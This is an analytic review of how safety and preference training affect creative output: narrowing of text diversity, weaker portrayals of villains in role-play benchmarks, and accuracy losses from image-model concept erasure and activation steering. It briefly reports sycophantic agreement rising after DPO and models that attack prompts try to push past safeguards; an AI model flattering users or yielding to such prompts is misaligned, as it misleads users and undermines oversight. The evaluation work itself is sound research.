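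Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly. A larger β should keep the model closer to its SFT version and so preserve more variety. When Kirk and colleagues increased β, the quality of the summaries fell, as expected, but so did their diversity. Because the model uses the same weights for every story, a safety reward could also affect harmless stories, even if it scores them all alike. The formula shows that raters' taste is enough to cause narrowing, but not that it is the cause in any particular model.

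### Narrow examples and fewer next words

SFT can reduce a model's diversity before preference training begins. The Think version of Olmo 3 lost most of its diversity during SFT, when it was trained on about 2.3 million answers written by two other models. Karouzos and colleagues think the loss came from relying on so few sources. When the developers retrained the same checkpoint on answers from a wider range of sources to make the Instruct version, it regained a median of 40% of the lost diversity.

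The researchers also tested models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. These kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average and nearly all of it on stories. But a model judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, far less often than it preferred the fully trained models' stories. The rewards had nothing to do with fiction, so the training did not reduce the stories' diversity or improve their quality.

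One of the Think version's steepest losses of diversity, a 78% drop, came on PRISM, a set of conversations that touch on contested values. Safety training might explain the drop, since developers have reason to make models cautious about such topics. Karouzos and colleagues attribute it to the use of only two teacher models, which could hardly represent the full range of opinion. Their data can't rule out either explanation, and both could be true if the teachers had learned caution from safety training.

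All these kinds of training can lower the branching factor, the number of plausible next words at each point in a text. If H is the entropy, in bits, of the model's next-word probabilities, the branching factor is 2^H. It is 1 if a single word has probability 1, and 4 if four words each have probability 1/4.

Mohammadi measured entropy while the two Llama-2 models continued a sentence about the head of a startup company. Counting only the five most likely tokens (words or pieces of words) at each step, the average was 1.48 bits for the base model and 0.96 for the chat model. This is equivalent to choosing among about 2.8 equally likely tokens at each step for the base model and 1.9 for the chat model. These numbers multiply with each step, so over ten tokens the base model has the equivalent of about 28,500 equally likely continuations and the chat model has about 780.

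A low branching factor is better seen as a sign of narrowing than as a separate cause, because any training that concentrates probability on fewer words will lower it. It is also a poor guide to whether the plots are alike, since many of the base model's 28,500 continuations would be paraphrases or nonsense. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests, the finished model, Think, used a much richer mix of phrases than the base model but told more similar stories. The length-corrected distinct n-gram score for stories rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

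*Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also separates the diversity of next-token predictions from the diversity of finished outputs, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. A tester with two versions of an open model could still use the branching factor as a quick first check. If training on safety data does not change it on harmless prompts, a large change in the stories is less likely.

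### Restoring variety without losing protection

Variety and safety need to be measured together, because a remedy that restores variety by undoing the safety training would be useless to a developer. Janiak and colleagues measured both at different temperatures. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the DPO model's average embedding distance from 0.093 to 0.264, while its rate of unsafe answers on DataAdvisor stayed between 2% and 3%. The PPO model's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.4% to 2%. Within this temperature range, developers could get much more variety with little or no loss of safety, though the answers became less concise.

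Raising the temperature increased the SFT model's diversity just as much as the DPO model's, so it didn't close the gap between them. At 0.1 there was hardly any gap, because the SFT model's average was only 0.095. A tester who compared the models only at a low temperature would have concluded that DPO had no effect on diversity. The experiment didn't test temperatures above 1.0, the ordinary setting for many models, so it can't show how higher temperatures affect safety.

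Best-of-N sampling is another option because it doesn't change the model's weights. Kirk and colleagues suggest it may suit problems like toxicity, because recognising a toxic text is probably easier than never writing one. In the experiments by Janiak and colleagues, it worked only on requests like those in the training data, where choosing the best of 16 answers cut unsafe answers from 20% to 8%. On DataAdvisor, 74% of answers were still unsafe, down from 91%.

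If each answer to a DataAdvisor request had the same independent 91% chance of being unsafe, all 16 would be unsafe only about 23% of the time. The actual figure is 74%, so either unsafe answers cluster on certain requests, or the reward model often scores an unsafe answer above a safe one, or both. A better reward model could fix only the second problem. The method also requires generating 16 times as much text for every answer.

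Other remedies still need to be tested for safety. Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing SFT examples from more sources, and they list proposals for changing the training objective to reward variety. They did not measure whether any of these changes makes a model more willing to answer harmful requests, though more varied examples could include more varied ways of complying.

Verbalized Sampling is a prompting method in which the user asks the model for several answers with an estimated probability for each, then picks one at random. It doesn't change the model's weights. A safety test should check every answer on the list, because the user will see them all, including those to which the model assigned a low probability. The test should also compare the list with the same number of answers from separate requests, since a larger set of answers can contain more variety just because of its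 size.

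## Testing whether safety training weakens villains and dark fiction

Safety training could make a model's villains unconvincing without making its stories less varied. Two studies have measured how well models play immoral characters. Both found a weakness and attribute it to alignment, but their evidence for the weakness is stronger than their evidence that alignment causes it.

### Characters at four moral levels

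In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called Moral RolePlay from CoSER, a collection of scenes from novels. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the characters into four levels: moral paragons (such as Jean Valjean from *Les Misérables*), flawed but good characters, egoists, and villains (such as Joffrey Baratheon, the cruel young king in *Game of Thrones*). Villains made up only 2.6% of the full dataset, so the researchers drew a test set of 800 characters, 200 from each level.

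The tested model receives a character's profile, a scene and an instruction to perform as an expert actor. A model judge then looks for speech, actions or thoughts that don't fit the character. Across all models, the average score was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed heroes, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains.

The largest drop, 0.43, is between flawed heroes and egoists, while the drop from egoists to villains is only 0.09. If safety training were the main cause, we might expect the second drop to be larger, because portraying a murderous character comes much closer to breaking safety rules than portraying a selfish one.

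### Scoring one villain

For each flaw, the judge deducts between 1 and 5 points. The character's score is

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T,

where D is the sum of the deductions, Dₘ is the largest single deduction and T is the number of times the character speaks.

In one published example, two villains meet outside a tower. Maeve, a manipulative fairy queen, wants to get in, and Erawan, a paranoid king, guards his power. When Claude Opus 4.1 played the scene with reasoning on, the judge deducted 5 points because Maeve gave away the location of a key too easily and 3 because she snarled and raged, so D is 8 and Dₘ is 5. The example doesn't include the number of turns, but if Maeve spoke eight times, her score would be 5 − 4 − 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7. GLM-4.6, which scored highest on villains, lost only 4 points as Maeve, for a reckless provocation. With eight turns, its score would be 5 − 2 − 0.4 +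 1.2 = 3.8.

The score includes a bonus for turns because a longer part has more room for mistakes. Three extra turns without a flaw add 0.45, slightly more than the drop in score from flawed heroes to egoists, so a tester should check that characters at each level have about the same number of turns.

### Shouting in place of scheming

In Claude's version of the scene, Maeve calls Erawan an "arrogant fool", and he shoves her and threatens to send her back "in pieces". In GLM's version, the two probe each other with calculated smiles, and neither gains much advantage. Yi and colleagues report that models often replace manipulation with open aggression, as Claude did here. The penalties fit this pattern. Hypocritical and deceitful villains had the highest averages (3.55 and 3.54), while Francis Begbie, the violent and impulsive thug in *Trainspotting*, was among the easiest to play, with a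 penalty of 1.29.

Yi and colleagues suggest that safety guardrails penalise deceptive language more than aggression. They didn't test this, and it fits poorly with a villain who threatens to dismember someone, since developers also train models to avoid violent threats. Deceit may be harder to write than anger, because a schemer has to say one thing while wanting another, and the writer has to keep track of who knows what. The judge could also be marking convincing liars as out of character because they sound sincere.

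Some of the penalties also conflict with the safety explanation. Loyal paragons had an average penalty of 3.43, higher than the 3.33 for cruel villains, although no safety policy discourages loyalty.

### Comparing models from different developers

Yi and colleagues argue that the portrayal of villains suffers most in highly aligned models. Their evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came 10th and 16th among 18 entries on their villain leaderboard, although both rank near the top of Arena, a general ranking of chatbots. But they did not vary or measure any model's safety training, and models from different companies differ in many other ways. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max ranked below every Claude model, and Grok 4, whose developer has a reputation for looser rules, came 13th.

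A low villain score can also mean a model is poor at role-play in general, so the drop from its paragon score to its villain score better measures a problem specific to villains. The table gives this drop for the seven models that Yi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Fall without reasoning | Fall with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
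| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The Claude models fall by 0.72 on average and the others by 0.62, though Grok 4 Fast falls slightly more than the Claude average. Switching reasoning on or off changes Qwen3-Max's fall by 0.21, about twice the difference between the two groups. These results only very weakly support the claim about highly aligned models.

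Reasoning lowered the average villain score slightly, from 2.59 to 2.57, and Yi and colleagues suggest that it may make models overly cautious. But reasoning lowered the score for flawed heroes more, from 3.14 to 3.09. *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (2025) found that step-by-step reasoning can make role-play worse in general, so the effect may have nothing to do with villains.

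### Rewriting heroes as villains

Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*. They wrote profiles of 211 characters, 109 famous and 102 invented, and used GPT-4o to classify 106 as moral and 105 as immoral. Five open models then played the characters.

One test uses CoSER's method, in which three characters act out a scene over 18 turns. GPT-4o scores how human the characters seem (anthropomorphism), how well they match their profiles (character fidelity) and how good the story is. The characters' fame and the layout of their profiles made little difference. But for every model, scenes with two or three immoral characters scored 5.9 to 9.2 points lower than scenes with one or none. A scene with one villain and two heroes counts as moral, so the comparison doesn't separately test one of the most common arrangements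 in fiction.

The researchers also had Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrite the profiles with the opposite morality. The rewrites kept the same length, level of detail, and basic attributes such as name and age.

| CoSER score | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Moral characters, original | 38.06 | 44.82 |
| The same characters made immoral | 15.89 | 24.93 |
| Immoral characters, original | 29.66 | 35.60 |
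| The same characters made moral | 33.13 | 37.39 |

These results show that the gap depends on the content of the profile, not on which characters were in each group. The size of the fall is harder to interpret because the rewriting itself probably lowered scores. Heroes rewritten as villains scored about 14 points lower on Qwen than characters who were villains from the start. The rewriting may have produced cartoonish villains or contradicted what the model had learned about a famous hero.

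The smaller gains in the other direction are more convincing because scores rose despite any damage from rewriting. Rewriting heroes as different heroes would show how much damage rewriting alone causes.

### A criterion that counts against villains

In Jun and colleagues' other test, PersonaGym, a character answers single interview questions, and the answers are scored from 1 to 5 on five criteria. Immoral characters averaged 0.20 to 0.35 points lower than moral ones. But one criterion, toxicity control, rewards avoiding toxic language, so a convincing portrayal of a brutal character loses points. The table separates toxicity control from the other four criteria. Negative numbers mean that immoral characters scored lower.

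| Model | Gap in toxicity control | Average gap on the other four criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −1.88 | +0.03 |
| Qwen3-235B | −1.48 | −0.05 |
| Mistral Small | −1.27 | −0.08 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −1.22 | +0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1.32 | −0.02 |

Almost the whole gap comes from toxicity control, and the low scores on it suggest that the models let immoral characters say nasty things rather than making them too nice. CoSER has no toxicity criterion, so its results are better evidence that the portrayals themselves are weaker.

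### Before and after preference tuning

To find out whether alignment causes the gap, Jun and colleagues ran the CoSER test on three successive checkpoints of Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct. The last row of the table adds the developers' overall safety scores for the same checkpoints, published in *Olmo 3* (2025). Higher scores mean safer models.

| | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
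|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, moral | 19.70 | 25.42 | 26.81 |
| Average score, immoral | 15.37 | 17.79 | 20.28 |
| Character fidelity, moral | 15.88 | 16.67 | 15.24 |
| Character fidelity, immoral | 13.44 | 7.01 | 7.58 |
| Developers' safety score | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

Jun and colleagues report that DPO widened the average gap between moral and immoral scenes from 4.53 to 7.63 points. The 4.53 figure appears to be an error, since 19.70 − 15.37 is 4.33, but the gap grew either way.

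The gap widened even though the average for immoral scenes rose by 2.4 points, because the average for moral scenes rose by 5.7. A reader might conclude that DPO had damaged dark fiction by looking only at the gap, or that it had helped by looking only at the average for immoral scenes.

Scores on the separate criteria explain the difference. After DPO, story quality in immoral scenes rose from 26.66 to 39.95, while character fidelity, or how well the villains matched their profiles, fell by nearly half. DPO may therefore help a writer who wants any good crime story, but it probably makes the model less useful to one who has already designed a particular murderer.

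The fall in fidelity is the best evidence so far that a stage of post-training weakens villains, but it comes from one model and one training run. Jun and colleagues point out that the fidelity gap was statistically significant after DPO but not before. That comparison doesn't test whether the change in the gap is significant.

### Was that stage safety training?

The DPO stage was mostly general preference tuning. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's DPO data included 125,000 pairs in which the preferred answer came from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 covered multi-turn conversations. About 6% of the prompts for the related Think version came from safety datasets, according to the developers' list of sources.

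DPO also lowered the model's safety score from 92.1 to 88.9 on the developers' own measure. The fidelity gap was smallest in the safest of the three checkpoints and largest in the least safe. If learning to be safe weakened the villains, we would expect the gap to be largest in the safest checkpoint.

Results for the smaller 7B version are mixed. Its safety score rose only from 89.5 to 89.9 during DPO, but *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) found that DPO increased the share of unsafe answers to harmful requests.

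The safety examples could still have had an effect. A model could become more willing to answer harmful requests and also more reluctant to play a cruel character. But the checkpoints give no particular reason to blame the safety examples rather than the much larger amount of other data.

A tendency to agree with people could also explain the weaker villains. *Sycophantic Agreement* found that the 7B version's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO. A model that has learned to agree with whoever is speaking might write a villain who gives in too easily, even if none of its training examples mentioned safety. Nobody has tested whether sycophancy and weak villains are connected in this model, but a tester could measure both at each checkpoint.

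### Human ratings and a way to strengthen villains

Jun and colleagues had three people rate a sample of the outputs from 1 to 5, with instructions not to reward or penalise a character's morals. In the CoSER scenes, moral characters averaged 3.19 and immoral ones 2.69 for Qwen3-8B, and 3.63 and 3.39 for Mistral Small. In the interviews, the gaps were only 0.21 and 0.13. The raters scored immoral characters lower even without a toxicity criterion, so the models are probably slightly worse at portraying them.

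Only one person rated each output, so the study has no measure of how well raters agreed. The published human ratings don't cover the Olmo checkpoints, so the finding that fidelity halved after DPO depends on GPT-4o's judgement. Testing GPT-4o on matched light and dark texts would help check that judgement.

Jun and colleagues have one good piece of evidence against judge bias. GPT-4o gave higher fidelity scores to villains strengthened by their method, which requires no retraining. A judge that merely rewarded niceness should have scored those villains lower.

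The method runs the model twice at each step, once with the full profile and once with the immoral parts removed. If z is the score of a candidate next word, the new score is

z_new = z_full + α(z_full − z_clean),

with α set to 1. Suppose "flatters" scores 2.0 with the full profile and 1.0 with the cleaned one, while "apologises" scores 2.2 and 2.4. Normally "apologises" would be more likely. The new scores are 3.0 for "flatters" and 2.0 for "apologises", so the villain is now more likely to flatter.

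For scenes with mostly immoral characters, this raised Qwen3-8B's fidelity from 6.39 to 14.38 and Mistral Small's from 15.78 to 24.38. Human ratings of immoral characters rose from 2.69 to 3.25 for Qwen but only from 3.39 to 3.47 for Mistral. Since the weights didn't change, the models must already have been able to play better villains than they normally did. That fits the idea that training suppresses villainy, but it doesn't show which kind of training is responsible.

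The improvement made the models slightly less safe. The share of the immoral characters' lines that a separate safety model flagged rose from 0.30% to 0.69% for Qwen and from 0.22% to 0.50% for Mistral. Jun and colleagues note that checking single lines would miss harm that builds up over a long conversation.

### When a weaker villain is the intended result

Developers may want some of this loss. A judge scoring fidelity might mark down an expert poisoner for being vague about the dose, even if the safety policy requires the vagueness. Maeve manipulates another fictional character, but a chatbot playing a manipulative lover would be manipulating a real person. Jun and colleagues also warn that a malicious user could steer an immoral character towards harmful ends. A developer could reasonably accept less convincing manipulation in a companion app than in a tool for novelists.

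Lai, Song and colleagues (2026) studied the choices models make when playing a character. Their *RoleCDE* contains nearly 240,000 dilemmas in which a role's values conflict with ordinary morality. The models they tested systematically chose the moral option, even when explicitly told to play the role. This tendency varied a lot with the type of role but little with the difficulty of the dilemma. Further training on the dilemmas reduced it without harming role-play in general. The tendency is a flaw when a model writes villains, but a developer might want it in a model that can take real actions.

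Most of the failures in the Maeve scene have no such justification, because giving away the location of the key makes nobody safer. A tester could check each deduction against the written safety policy and report two totals, one for losses the policy requires and one for the rest. If a villain loses 8 points and only 2 are for withholding a recipe, the other 6 are a creative loss with no safety benefit.

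### Stories that avoid conflict

These role-play tests supply the villain and the scene, so they can't show whether a model would leave villains out if the prompt didn't ask for one. The moralistic endings in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study and the toned-down emotion in Li, Qu and Chang's hint at such a tendency, but neither study compared versions of a model with and without safety training.

A direct test would use harmless prompts that leave the mood open, such as "Write a story about two lighthouse keepers". Readers would record whether the characters want incompatible things, whether anyone suffers a lasting loss and whether the ending is happy. Suppose 30% of a model's stories end unhappily before post-training and 10% afterwards. The safety examples might have caused the drop, but so might raters' preference for pleasant writing. If a version post-trained without the safety examples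 ended 11% of its stories unhappily, those examples would have caused little of the drop.

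## Testing what safety methods cost in images

A safety method that stops an image model from drawing nudity or gore can also make harmless pictures worse. The model might leave out the yellow beak that a prompt asked for, draw every lighthouse keeper in the same pose, or lose the ability to imitate a painting style that resembles something forbidden. There is good evidence that safety methods can make models miss details in prompts, but much less evidence that they reduce variety or remove styles.

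### How the methods work

Filtering the training data acts earliest, and it can change more than the content it targets. OpenAI reported in 2022 that after it filtered sexual and violent pictures out of the training data for DALL-E 2, an image model now long out of date, the model drew women less often. OpenAI's remedy was to reweight the data, making some of the remaining pictures count for more in training. If a collection has 100 pictures of women and 100 of men, and a filter removes 20 pictures of women and 5 of men, counting each remaining picture of a woman 1.25 times and each remaining picture of a man about 1.05 times restores the balance. But if the filter removes every picture of some kind, such as painted nudes, reweighting can't bring them back because none are left to count for more.

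Safe Latent Diffusion, which Patrick Schramowski and colleagues published in 2023, changes neither the data nor the weights. At each step, an image model normally predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third prediction, for a text that lists unsafe content, and pushes the picture away from it:

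e = e₀ + g × [(eₚ − e₀) − m × (eₛ − e₀)].

Here e₀, eₚ and eₛ are the predictions with no text, with the user's prompt and with the unsafe text. g sets how closely the picture follows the prompt, and m sets how strongly the method steers the picture away from the unsafe content. The method sets m to zero wherever the picture isn't already moving towards that content, so a picture of a plain lighthouse should hardly change.

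Other methods retrain the text encoder. The developer collects pairs of prompts such as "a keeper pours poison into a cup" and "a keeper pours tea into a cup". The encoder learns to give the unsafe prompt the embedding of the safe one, so the image network never receives an embedding for poison. The training also keeps the embedding of each harmless prompt close to its old one.

Concept erasure can also target the image network. For example, a developer can leave the text encoder unchanged and train the image network to respond to the word "nude" as it would to a neutral prompt.

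The newest methods steer the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a prompt. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, collected 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts and averaged the difference between their activations to get a vector v that points from unsafe towards safe. While the model runs, they replace each activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the steering. This simple version steers every prompt equally, whether it asks for a harmless picture or a violent one.

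### Better FID, worse pictures

Developers usually check for side effects with FID, which compares a group of generated images with a group of real ones, and CLIPScore, which rates how well each image fits its prompt overall. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve earlier safety methods. Developers reported both scores for ten of them and only one score for the other two.

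Yousaf and colleagues retested eight methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and also tested SAGE, a method of their own. They used TIFA, in which a second model answers specific questions about each picture, such as how many vases it shows. The table shows SAGE and six of the other methods. "Unsafe images" is the average success rate across five sets of prompts meant to produce nudity, most of them written to get around safeguards. Lower is better for that column and for FID.

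| Method | What it changes | Unsafe images | FID | CLIPScore | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 67.6% | 17.23 | 26.5 | 76.3 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | Noise predictions | 59.8% | 21.85 | 25.5 | 73.9 |
| RECE | Image network | 18.1% | 17.51 | 26.0 | 74.8 |
| MACE | Image network | 7.4% | 24.87 | 23.8 | 62.6 |
| SafeCLIP | Text encoder | 38.1% | 33.40 | 22.3 | 60.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 0.4% | 20.67 | 23.9 | 63.1 |
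| DES | Text encoder | 1.0% | 16.23 | 25.5 | 71.6 |
| SAGE | Text encoder | 1.2% | 15.93 | 26.4 | 75.4 |

DES stopped nearly all the unsafe images and did little harm by the usual scores. Its FID was better than the original model's, and its CLIPScore fell by only one point. But its TIFA score fell from 76.3 to 71.6, a loss of 6.2%. The drop was largest on questions about food, at 13.0 points (from 84.1 to 71.1), and only 1.2 points on questions about where objects are. It isn't clear why training a model to avoid nudity would lower the food score most.

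Yousaf and colleagues call the gap between the usual scores and TIFA an "illusion of high utility". The phrase fits FID, because DES got a better FID score from a change that made the pictures less accurate. It fits CLIPScore less well, because CLIPScore ranks the study's ten versions of the model in the same order as TIFA, except that DES and Safe Latent Diffusion tie. The damage did lower CLIPScore, but a drop from 26.5 to 25.5 looks too small to worry about. CLIPScore can still be wrong about single pictures. In the paper's examples, pictures with a missing yellow beak or the wrong vases scored higher than the correct ones.

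Stronger protection doesn't always come with larger losses. SafeCLIP lost the most accuracy and still let through 38% of the attacks, while SAGE stopped nearly all of them and lost 1.2%. The four preference-tuning methods that Janiak and colleagues compared showed a similar pattern for text, where the safest models were not the least varied.

Tests with simple prompts may understate how much safety methods hurt creative work, because artists often write long prompts. On 100 harmless prompts averaging 66 words, the original model scored 56.1 and DES scored 44.5, a drop of 21%. The score fell 39% with AdvUnlearn and 6% with SAGE. GPT-4o judged these images, so the scores also depend on how well it can check a long list of details.

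### Prompts that move closer together

Yousaf and colleagues think the text-encoder methods do their damage by squeezing the embeddings of harmless prompts together. If "two golden retrievers" and "three golden retrievers" get nearly the same embedding, the image network has little to tell it how many dogs to draw. To measure this, they scale each prompt's embedding zᵢ to length 1 and calculate the spread of B prompts around their average z̄:

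S = (1/B) × Σ ‖zᵢ − z̄‖².

The spread ratio is the spread after safety training divided by the spread before:

R = S_after / S_before.

For embeddings of length 1, this spread is proportional to the mean embedding distance used to compare stories. DES had a ratio of 0.80, so the average distance between harmless prompts fell by 20%. AdvUnlearn, which lost far more accuracy, had a ratio of 0.72.

The pattern also appears within DES. Food prompts had the lowest spread ratio, 0.68, and the largest loss. Across prompt categories, the correlation between the spread ratio and the loss in TIFA was −0.86.

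Prompts can also change neighbours without moving closer together overall. Yousaf and colleagues list each prompt's five nearest neighbours before and after training, then divide the number of prompts on both lists by the number on at least one. If three of the five neighbours stay the same, the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. This overlap correlated with the loss at −0.90.

Both correlations are based on about a dozen categories and a single method, and food, an extreme case, could account for much of each. The explanation also can't cover every kind of damage, since MACE changes the image network and leaves the prompt embeddings alone, yet its TIFA score still fell 18%.

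### The proposed repair

SAGE gives stronger evidence for the explanation because it changes the suspected cause. It starts from DES and adds two penalties to the training. One is

max(0, S_before − S_after),

which is zero unless the spread shrinks. The other penalises changes in how similar each prompt is to its 15 nearest neighbours. DES already held each harmless prompt near its old position, but it did so one prompt at a time. Small moves in different directions could still bring two prompts together.

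| Version | Unsafe images | TIFA |
|---|---|---|
| DES | 1.0% | 71.6 |
| DES with the spread penalty | 1.1% | 74.5 |
| DES with the neighbour penalty | 1.7% | 76.0 |
| SAGE (both penalties) | 1.2% | 75.4 |

The spread penalty alone recovered about 60% of the lost accuracy with almost no loss of protection. SAGE recovered about 80%, with a spread ratio of 0.96. On food questions, SAGE's score rose to 83.5, close to the original model's 84.1. On GenEval, another test of objects, colours and counts, the original model scored 60.8, DES 56.7 and SAGE 59.8.

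Most of these results concern Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, and training against nudity alone. SAGE worked less well on the slightly newer Stable Diffusion 2.1. Its TIFA score was 75.7, compared with 79.1 for the original model, and 12.2% of the attacks still succeeded.

Images may also match their prompts less well when a safety method targets more kinds of content. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a CLIPScore of 26.5 without SAGE, 26.3 when SAGE targeted nudity, and 24.9 when it also targeted violence and illegal activity. The larger drop matters for crime and horror artists, who need pictures of violence more often than most users do. CLIPScore tended to understate losses in the earlier comparison, so the drop in accuracy could be larger than 1.6 points suggests.

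### Stronger steering on newer models

Steering is easy to test at several strengths because the tester only has to change α. Poppi and colleagues did this on four recent image models. They computed the safe direction in a language model, Llama 3.1, and converted it for each image model with a mapping fitted on harmless text. The table shows results for their strongest mapping from Llama, which only rotates the direction, with α at 3 for Z-Image-Turbo and 5 for the others. CLIP similarity serves the same purpose as CLIPScore.

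| Model | Unsafe images, before and after | CLIP similarity, before and after | FID, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux1-Schnell | 30.7%, 3.8% | 0.319, 0.308 | 29.2, 34.4 |
| Flux1-Dev | 28.6%, 3.5% | 0.309, 0.284 | 34.5, 49.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 38.4%, 8.7% | 0.332, 0.297 | 31.5, 43.1 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4%, 0.2% | 0.319, 0.249 | 31.7, 73.5 |

Flux1-Schnell became much safer with a modest loss of quality. Z-Image-Turbo became almost perfectly safe, but its FID more than doubled and its images of harmless subjects matched their prompts much less closely. This contradicts the paper's general claim that the safety gains don't reduce quality.

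The difference may arise because the Flux models have two text encoders and the researchers steered only one, so the other still passed on the original prompt. That can't fully explain it, since Flux1-Dev also has two encoders and its FID rose by nearly three times as much as Flux1-Schnell's.

Some of the drop in unsafe images on Z-Image-Turbo may come from general damage to the model's output. When Poppi and colleagues pushed its activations in a random direction, unrelated to safety, unsafe images fell from 30.4% to 17.1%. A model that draws everything worse will also draw fewer recognisable nudes. On Flux1-Schnell, a random push reduced unsafe images only from 30.7% to 28.1%. A gentler mapping beat the random push on Z-Image-Turbo on all three measures, with 10.5% unsafe images against 17.1%, an FID of 42.2 against 45.8, and a CLIP similarity of 0.287 against 0.274, so the safe direction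 does add something beyond general damage. Studies of steering should include a random push of the same size so that testers can separate protection from damage.

Where a method steers the model also matters. In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered FLUX.1 Dev at three points and generated ten images for each unsafe prompt. Their FID figures are far too low to come from the usual comparison with photographs, and seem to measure how much steering changed the model's images.

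| Where they steered | Unsafe images | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 24.7% | |
| Text encoder | 20.5% | 1.44 |
| Middle of the image network | 18.9% | 6.36 |
| Late in the image network | 24.4% | 11.89 |

Late steering disturbed the images most and made them hardly any safer. By that stage, the model is working on texture and layout, so there may be no separate representation of the unsafe content left to remove. One of the two steering methods replaces part of each activation, and with it the disturbance grew sharply as steering strength increased. The complete method, which chooses where and how to steer, reduced the share of unsafe images to 11.5%.

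Azam, Rahmani and Akhtar (2026), in *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, report almost no loss in CLIPScore at any strength of their safety method. They took FLUX.1-dev with an added component that makes it draw explicit pictures, then changed which words and regions the model attends to at each step. As they raised the strength from zero to its highest setting, the share of images with nudity fell from 56.3% to 53.3%, then 45.5% and finally 39.6%. CLIPScore on ordinary captions stayed between 30.98 and 31.01.

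A flat CLIPScore is mildly reassuring, since CLIPScore fell along with accuracy on Stable Diffusion 1.4. But these captions describe everyday scenes, and a test like TIFA could still reveal missing details. The protection was also limited, because nudity appeared in almost two-fifths of the images even at the highest setting.

In the same experiment, three methods that edit or erase concepts left CLIPScore between 30.93 and 31.03, but nudity stayed between 53.8% and 59.4%, about where it started. Xue and colleagues also found that SAFREE, an existing safety method, increased unsafe images on FLUX.1 Dev, although it reduced them on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. When an old method does little damage to a new model's images, the reason may simply be that it no longer has any effect on that model.

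### Accurate pictures can still be identical

TIFA checks how faithfully each image follows its prompt, so ten identical pictures can all pass without showing any diversity. A model that leaves out details from the prompt could even appear more diverse, because a cup that should be red would come out in several colours.

The squeezed embeddings suggest that pictures for different prompts may become more alike, but they don't show whether pictures for the same prompt do. Ten pictures for one prompt all start from the same embedding and differ because of random noise, so their variety could stay the same even if the embeddings for different prompts moved much closer together.

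None of the four safety studies above includes in its main results a score for how much images of the same harmless prompt vary. Yousaf and colleagues generated one image per prompt for TIFA. Xue and colleagues generated ten, but used them to count unsafe images. The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which preference tuning nearly halved the effective number of different images per prompt. That tuning aimed to produce images people like, so the result can't show how a safety method would affect variation.

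Tan and colleagues also measured the released versions of several models. Out of 100 images per prompt, the effective number was 8.5 for the older SDXL, 5.1 for FLUX and 2.8 for Qwen-Image. Qwen-Image has little variety for a safety method to remove, so a small loss there wouldn't show that the method is harmless on other models.

Testers also need to measure the finished pictures. In the models that Tan and colleagues tuned, a fixed schedule sets how much random noise enters at each step. That amount stays the same even as the pictures become more alike, so it can't serve as a quick check the way the branching factor does for text.

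A direct test takes little effort for anyone who can run the model. The tester generates ten pictures for each of 100 harmless prompts with the safety method off, then generates them again with the method on, reusing each picture's starting noise. Comparing the Vendi scores of the two sets for each prompt shows whether variety fell, and the matched pairs show what changed. For example, if the people in all ten pictures turn to face the viewer when the method is on, the pairs make that easy to see.

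### Damage to neighbouring concepts and styles

Erasing a concept can change how a model applies nearby words in a prompt. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that after "couch" is erased, a prompt containing "large couch" can produce an oversized cat or wine glass, because the model's attention to "large" shifts to other objects in the scene. The size of this effect depends on the erasure method. In a test with doughnuts, "large" transferred to the doughnuts more with UCE than with RECE.

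Erasing nudity with MACE also harmed images of harmless, unrelated subjects. Its TIFA score on food questions fell from 84.1 to 54.9. On GenEval, its scores fell from 73.4 to 36.4 for colours and from 34.9 to 8.8 for drawing two objects together. RECE lost only 3.9 points on food, so erasure in the image network doesn't have to do this much harm, but RECE also let through more than twice as many attacks as MACE.

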